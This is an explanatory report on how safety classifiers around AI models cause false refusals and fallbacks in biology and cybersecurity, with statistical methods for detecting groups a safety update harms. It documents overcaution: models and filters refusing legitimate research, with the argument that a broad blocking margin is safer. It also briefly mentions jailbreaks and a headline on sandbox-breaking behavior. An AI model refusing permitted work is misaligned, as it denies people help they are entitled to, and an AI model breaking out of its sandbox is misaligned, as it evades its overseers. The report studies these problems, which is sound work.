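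For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Everyday health questions, such as a patient asking about a blood test, now mostly reached Fable 5. Dual-use research requests still fell back, so a virologist gained almost nothing, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks is therefore another average over very different groups. Unless the mix of requests changed, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks under the old filter were for requests that Anthropic later considered safe enough to allow.

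Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that blocks fell in September partly because the company began allowing users to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. The part of the drop due to this policy change doesn't mean that the classifier became better at recognising harmless requests.

The figures for Fable 5.2 come from early testing in three of Anthropic's products, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. They also reveal roughly how the blocks were divided. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all blocks on Fable 5.1, and $c$ is the share from cybersecurity, then

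$$0.60\,c + 0.40\,(1 - c) = 0.55$$

which gives $c = 0.75$. About three quarters of the blocks would have been in cybersecurity, and about two thirds would still be there in Fable 5.2.

Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cyber blocks (0.4 × 0.4). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different products. It also starts from the filter in place before Fable 5.1, which was stricter on coding than the filter at launch.

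These figures are all relative reductions, not false-positive rates. A 60% cut could take a security analyst from ten blocked requests in a hundred to four, or from 90 to 36. Anthropic's billing policy gives a hint about which filter makes more mistakes. To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 that a filter blocks before any answer appears. These include biology requests but not cybersecurity requests because, according to its help page, false-positive rates were lowest for biology and two other categories as of September. For rival models, the nearest comparison is still an outside audit such as BioSecBench-Refusal, which used researchers' tasks instead of real traffic.

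### Separating the filter from the model

Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, any difference between them comes from the safeguards around the model. In a comparison Anthropic published for version 5.1, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself. When a filter triggered, an Opus model finished the task.

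This is close to a before-and-after experiment, but like other averages, the 5.1-point loss doesn't show how many tasks were affected. If the filters caused the whole loss, they must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks, because a task can't lose more than its full score. If they affected 10% of the tasks, the average loss on those was 51 points. Part of the gap could also be chance variation between runs. The measured loss from a filter also depends on how the tester scores a blocked task. On another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave blocked tasks a score of zero instead of letting a weaker model finish them.

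The fallbacks on Fable 5, the false alarms added in July and the improvements since then all come from filters. But the shared weights also went through safety training, so Mythos may still refuse some legitimate requests, and a comparison with Fable can't reveal those refusals.

The cause of the refusals in the student competition is harder to identify. Llama-3.3-70B is an open model that runs without an outside filter unless someone adds one, so its refusals probably came from training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ran on their companies' own systems, and the study doesn't distinguish the model's refusals from a filter's interventions.

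### The argument over the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to flag requests that were probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The main reason for the margin is that classifiers make mistakes. A classifier that flags only requests that look clearly dangerous will miss some dangerous ones. Moving the boundary outwards catches more of them but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic adds that the margin weakens jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to the harmless requests in the margin. In biology, some legitimate work also requires dangerous material. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

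Anthropic estimates that the broad biology filter also let the company release the model weeks or months sooner. A flagged user still gets an answer from a capable model, so a fallback is much milder than a refusal.

The calculation in the section on causes can be adapted to fallback. Let $p$ be the share of people making a certain request who mean harm. Let $\Delta H$ be the extra harm that such a person could do with Fable's answer instead of the weaker model's, and $\Delta V$ the extra value of Fable's answer to a legitimate user. Rerouting the request is worthwhile if

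$$p\,\Delta H > (1 - p)\,\Delta V$$

On a simple code review, the weaker model may do almost as well, so falling back to it prevents little harm and loses little value. On the hardest security problems, which only Fable can solve, both differences are large. The margin is hardest to justify for work that is difficult but of little use to attackers, such as debugging a large program. For such work, $\Delta V$ can be large while $\Delta H$ stays small, so the only good reason to block a request is that the classifier can't distinguish it from something worse.

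Defenders reply that refusals hinder them more than they hinder attackers. Campbell and colleagues argue that an attacker can choose a model without safety training or remove its refusals, while a defender inside a company usually has to use approved tools. During an attack, even a short delay can matter. About 100 security leaders made a similar case in an open letter covered by Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that losing Fable 5 disarmed defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, filled the gap. However, they were objecting to the US export order, which took the whole model away, not to Anthropic's filter.

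This reply is strongest for tasks that freely available models can already do, since a filter on Fable then slows down only people who obey the rules. It is weaker for abilities that no unrestricted model has, because an attacker can't get those elsewhere. Anthropic accepts much of this distinction, and its own scheme counts finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk work. Not all of its critics reject the margin. Suiche, for example, thought it sensible to launch with strict limits and relax them over time.

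Later events support both sides. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, even though they block 55% less. If so, more than half of the blocks on Fable 5.1 weren't necessary for that level of protection. But a better classifier may explain the reduction, and Anthropic didn't have that classifier in June. Either way, biologists and security workers bore nearly all of the harm before the revisions, while most of the people who gained from the early release worked in other fields.

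### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI let some professionals apply for looser limits. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and by November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through either, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Large customers don't need verification to use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

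Verifying accounts addresses the problem that the student competition exposed. Anyone can type that they are authorized, so it's reasonable for a model to ignore the claim or even treat it as suspicious. Once a company has checked an account, it can loosen the filter for that account whatever the prompt contains, so attackers can't get the same treatment just by copying a defender's wording.

Access has expanded unevenly. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its cyber programme offered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow, and its life sciences programme had enrolled only its first participants. As of November, the cyber programme didn't include Opus 5.5. People outside the programmes may also face a larger drop in capability than before when a security request is flagged. These requests went to Opus 4.8 in both June and November. It was Anthropic's next most capable model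 in June, but Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by November.

The programmes also suit established organisations better than students, freelancers or small laboratories, because these groups may find it harder to prove what their work is for. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, so a virologist in Nairobi with a legitimate project would have had to use Opus 5.

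## How to find the groups that an evaluation misses

Security researchers complained about Claude Fable 5's filters within a day of its release, but a drop in answer quality for Latvian speakers might never lead to a complaint that reaches the developer. To find such a drop before release, a developer has to choose which groups to test and then check whether any change in their results is real.

### Slices named in advance

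The simplest method is to label every test prompt with the features that might matter, then report results for each label. The groups in the earlier sections make a good starting list. Matched prompts work well for groups defined by dialect or identity.

Existing data sets seldom come with these labels. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluation results. Nearly all the slices used labels already in the data, such as subject or language, or easily computed features, such as text length.

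Searching for keywords is a poor way to find these groups. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews that discussed the hotel's location. A longer list of words found 65%, but compiling it required reading 30% of the relevant reviews.

The program SemSlicer uses language models to label texts. A user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into a yes-or-no question ("Is the text related to Muslim?"). A strong model can improve the question and label a few examples, and it writes extra examples if few texts match the criterion. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every text in the data set, and the texts that get a "yes" form the slice. Labelling 6,000 online comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

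SemSlicer is least accurate on rare groups. Its best setup had an average F1 score of 92 out of 100 on a hate speech test in which each group accounted for about one message in eight. On real comments, where each group appeared in 0.5% to 2.9% of the data, the best average F1 score was 59.

Labelling errors usually make a loss look smaller. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts labelled as belonging to a slice really do belong, the measured change is

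$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \pi\,\Delta_{\text{slice}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{others}}$$

If only half of the examples labeled as part of a slice belong there, a 20-point fall in the slice looks like a 10-point fall, assuming that nothing else changed. Similarly, a toxicity detector scored 10.7 points lower on comments that humans labeled as mentioning gay people than it did overall, but the gap was only 5.7 points with SemSlicer's labels.

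Even so, the program's labels identified all seven slices, out of 26, where the tested models did significantly worse, and wrongly flagged one other. Labels of this quality are good enough to show where to look, but a person should check them before anyone publishes the size of a loss.

### Searching for slices nobody has named

Named slices catch only the losses that somebody thought to look for. Slice discovery methods search the results for groups instead. An influential early one, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, was designed for images and medical signals, but its three steps would also work on prompts:

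1. Convert each input into an embedding that represents its meaning.
2. Divide the inputs into groups that are alike both in meaning and in the kind of error the model makes.
3. Compare each group's average embedding with those of thousands of candidate phrases, and use the closest phrase as its description.

The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every input comes from one of several hidden groups. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. Domino chooses the groups $S_j$ that maximise

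$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much errors count relative to meaning. If it is zero, the method groups inputs by meaning alone. If it is very large, a group may contain the same kind of error on unrelated subjects. *AIA²* (2026) combines both kinds of information to avoid these two problems. To study a safety update, a developer could replace $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ with whether the old and new versions of the model refused prompt $i$. The method would then group newly refused prompts on the same subject.

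Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 slices that they already knew the models handled badly. It found 36% of them, more than earlier methods did. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no group was harmed. Newer methods try to describe the groups better. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, describes them using concepts that an extra model must first be trained to recognise.

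Domino looks for one model's errors, whereas the method of Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, looks for places where two models differ. This suits a before-and-after comparison. For each word in a large collection of text, it joins a 768-number embedding of the word in context to the probabilities that the two models gave that word:

$$x_w = [\,e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}\,]$$

The two probabilities would have little influence beside 768 other numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up to make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns 3,000 features and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. For each feature, they collect the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50, and keep the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words differ enough. A language model describes what the words have in common,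 and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

One study compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Perplexity per word rose from 9.9 to 13.9, so the chat version was worse at predicting text on average. Yet it was better on 17 of the 26 features that the study's method found, many of them involving narrative style or common phrases. Here the average hid gains, but the same method could find hidden losses.

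The method measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it can't detect refusals without changes. A developer could embed whole prompts instead of words and add each version's probability of refusing, but Tjuatja and Neubig didn't test this. Their results also depend on how they set up the autoencoder.

Sometimes a developer has a few examples from a slice, perhaps from users' complaints, and wants to find the rest. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier to recognise members of the slice from a language model's internal states. They then ask a person whether the text the classifier is least sure of belongs to the slice, add the answer to the training data and repeat.

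On a collection of online comments, this method needed 2% to 10% of the available slice labels to do about as well as training on all of them. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 of the 12,504 labels gave 85.8% accuracy. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed a few hundred labels, while some slices defined by readers' reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. These results are encouraging for identity topics, but accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when a slice is rare. If 5% of prompts belong to a slice, a classifier that always answers "no" is 95% accurate.

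### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A list of prompts becomes a finding only when somebody looks at it and says which group the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked where an object detector was doing badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the detector's errors.

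The students wrote 180 hypotheses, for example that the detector missed broccoli on pizza. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched each description and found enough to test 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
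|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two programs. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

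Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs select errors. A program may return 20 photographs of snowy streets where the detector failed and leave out hundreds where it succeeded. Similarly, a search of prompts might return 20 vaccine questions that the model refused, even if it answers nearly all others. The developer therefore needs a new set of vaccine questions, chosen without regard to whether the model refused them.

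### A paired test of one slice

Suppose that a developer has collected 200 harmless requests for malware analysis and sends each one to a model before and after a safety update. With invented numbers, the results are:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version answers** | 160 | 24 |
| **Old version refuses** | 6 | 10 |

Refusals rise from 16 to 34, or from 8% to 17%, a net rise of 9 points. The two versions treat 170 of the prompts alike, so only the other 30 show a direction of change. If the update made no difference, each of these 30 would be as likely to switch one way as the other, and the developer would expect a split near 15 to 15. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one. With $b$ newly refused prompts and $c$ newly answered ones, the statistic is

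$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-6-1)^2}{30} \approx 9.6$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.002, so an update with no effect would produce a split this uneven about twice in 1,000 tests. The 95% interval for the rise is roughly 4 to 14 points.

Chatbots may also answer the same prompt differently each time. These random changes tend to go equally in both directions, so they don't bias the test, but they can hide a small loss. Running the old version twice shows how many random changes to expect. The developer also needs a reference slice, such as ordinary programming requests, to check whether refusals rose just as much there.

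### Testing 40 slices at once

A p-value of 0.002 for malware analysis would be convincing if that were the only slice tested, but it is less convincing if 40 slices were tested. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 40 tests would produce about two false positives on average even if the update changed nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The malware slice narrowly misses this threshold, so the result needs to be tested on a fresh sample before drawing a conclusion. Subtracting 1 in McNemar's formula is an optional correction for small counts. Without it, the p-value would be 0.0010, which is low enough to pass, but an exact calculation gives 0.0014, which is too high.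 Because the result depends on the version of the test, the developer should choose one before seeing the results.

Bonferroni is strict, and with many slices it misses a lot of real losses. The main alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many audits. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

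$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The developer then reports the $k$ slices with the smallest p-values. The limit $q$ is the highest false discovery rate the developer will tolerate. With 40 slices and $q = 0.10$, a slice can pass on its own if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, so the malware slice passes. With $q = 0.05$, the malware slice can't pass on its own, but it would pass if a second slice also had a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

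The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change which results count as significant. Tjuatja and Neubig predicted which of two models would more often write each of eight strings, such as tabs or commas, and six predictions had p-values below 0.05. Based on the published p-values, a Bonferroni correction would keep three of those six, while Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.05$ would keep all six.

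Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of slices that a team plans to investigate, because the team can tolerate a few false leads. Bonferroni is better when a single false alarm could lead to the wrong decision, such as withdrawing an update unnecessarily.

### Confirming a loss on new data

Both corrections assume that the developer chose the slices before looking at the results, whereas discovery methods use the results to choose them. A loss found this way therefore needs to be checked on new prompts, as does the largest loss among slices named in advance. Rewording the original 200 prompts isn't enough, because the new versions would mostly keep the peculiarities of the originals.

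Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much a second sample reduces false reports. They split their test questions in half, looked for error patterns in one half, and reported a pattern only if it appeared in the other half in the same direction and with a gap of at least 10 points. To count false reports, they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern could exist. With Benjamini–Hochberg alone, 5% to 7% of these audits reported at least one pattern. Adding the check on the other half lowered this to about 1.5%.

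They also tested their own screening method, JANUS, which sets its threshold by shuffling the slice labels. In most cases it gave more false reports than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, up to 8.5% even after the check on new data, so Benjamini–Hochberg looks like the better choice.

Requiring a second sample reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With 115 to 160 questions in total, JANUS and the check on new data together confirmed a real gap of 15 points in less than 10% of simulations. In the two larger designs, the gap had to be about 36 points for them to confirm it 80% of the time. In samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search program found groups with high error rates, but none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues tested passed their checks. Because power was so low, this doesn't show that the errors were spread evenly.

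A developer should therefore work out the sample size before the test. Let $\delta$ be the smallest net rise in refusals worth detecting, and let $\psi$ be the share of prompts likely to switch in either direction. The number of prompts needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{\psi} + z_\beta\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

$z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a single test at the 0.05 threshold and 3.23 for 40 slices with the Bonferroni correction.

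| Net rise in refusals | Prompts that switch | One slice tested | Each of 40 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 15% | 140 | 300 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 | 660 |
| 3 points | 8% | 700 | 1,470 |

The 200 prompts in the malware example were too few for a test of 40 slices, even if the true rise was 9 points. The second test needs fewer prompts because it covers only one slice and so requires no correction for multiple comparisons. But the first estimate is probably too high, so it would be wiser to plan for a true rise of 5 points and collect about 310 new prompts.

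If a slice makes up 0.5% of traffic, finding 310 prompts from it means sorting through about 62,000 conversations. Collecting or commissioning prompts for that slice is usually easier. The combined test set then no longer matches the mix of real traffic, so the developer has to weight each slice by its share of real traffic when calculating an overall score.

Testing the most suspicious slices first also saves effort. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that fix software bugs. It runs a few representative tasks from each slice on the new version, compares the agents' logs with those from the old version, and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Testing in this order found damaged slices sooner than testing in random order.

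This method may work less well for refusals. Muse and colleagues form slices of tasks in which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed, so that a few tasks can represent the rest. But a safety update can make the model refuse only some of the prompts in a slice, so a few prompts no longer represent the rest. In the malware example, three randomly chosen prompts would miss all 24 new refusals about 68% of the time.

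### What to record in each slice

Open refusals are the easiest outcome to count, but safety updates increasingly change other outcomes. Yuan and colleagues trained models to give a partial, safe answer where older models would have refused. Suppose such an update cuts open refusals in a slice of harmless questions from 20 to 5 but raises soft refusals, which are answers that leave out the substance, from 10 to 40. A count of open refusals would show an improvement, although more users go without help. An evaluation should count open refusals, soft refusals, full answers and fallbacks to a weaker model separately.

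Answer quality needs a separate comparison. In the malware example, it would cover the 160 prompts that both versions answered. People or a judge model can compare the two answers to each prompt without knowing which version wrote each one. To include refusals in the same measure, the developer can score each refusal as zero and average over all 200 prompts.

Harmful prompts on the same subject serve as a control, since a model that refuses fewer harmless requests may just have become less careful. Youden's J also requires the refusal rate on these harmful prompts.

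SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. With OpenAI's outside classifiers turned off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in SecureBio's biological misuse benchmark on evading screening. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests under similar conditions. A test with only harmless prompts could have made the new variant look like an improvement. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the benchmark. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

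The last thing to record is how often the judge is wrong. Suppose that it catches a share $t$ of real refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other replies. If both shares stay the same across the two versions, the measured change is

$$\Delta q = (t - f)\,\Delta r$$

where $\Delta r$ is the true change. With $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rise of 9 points looks like 7.7 points. This error is fairly harmless because it only shrinks the effect.

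A change in the wording of refusals is more dangerous. If the true refusal rate stays at 20% but the new wording raises $t$ from 0.70 to 0.90, the measured rate rises by 4 points and the update appears to have done harm. To detect this, people should label a sample of replies from both versions in every slice.

In a paired test, the best replies to check first are those to the prompts that switched. Suppose a person reads all 30 in the malware example and finds that four of the supposed new refusals were answers. The split becomes 20 to 6, and the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.011. Reading 30 replies takes little time, but the person also needs to read a sample of the other 170, because the judge may have missed some new refusals there.

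### What system cards report by slice

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safe the model's responses are in each category of harm, using difficult conversations based on real traffic. It covers over-refusal much more briefly. One chart plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. That may well be true on average, but the chart can't show whether Astra got worse on any topic or for any group of users.

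OpenAI tests some groups separately. Its card for Astra reports separate results for users under 18 in six categories, such as self-harm and eating disorders, and has a section on health. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a mental health benchmark. But the tests for under-18s measure whether the model protects teenagers enough, not whether it refuses questions they should be able to ask. None of the first nine sections of the Astra card has a heading on language, dialect or bias.

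OpenAI also ran its safety evaluations without the safeguards around the model. That is a sensible way to test the model itself, but it leaves out refusals by filters, which outnumbered the models' own refusals in most of the BioSecBench-Refusal tests.

Astra's training also creates a new group to evaluate separately. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If some of those flags are mistaken, the harm falls on a small group of people and hardly affects the overall false refusal rate. A separate false refusal rate for flagged users would measure that harm.

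Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Fable's safeguards stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. This warns people in those fields, but they also need to know how often the safeguards block harmless work, which the figures in Anthropic's announcements don't show.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the original Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is good practice, because the first shows what a user gets and the second shows how often Fable itself was unavailable.

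Companies could report far more than this without building anything new. OpenAI gave SecureBio variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards in the model or around it. SecureBio used them to study dangerous abilities and the strength of the safeguards. Running the same variants on harmless prompts from biologists, nurses and speakers of different languages would give the "before" scores that outside auditors almost never have.
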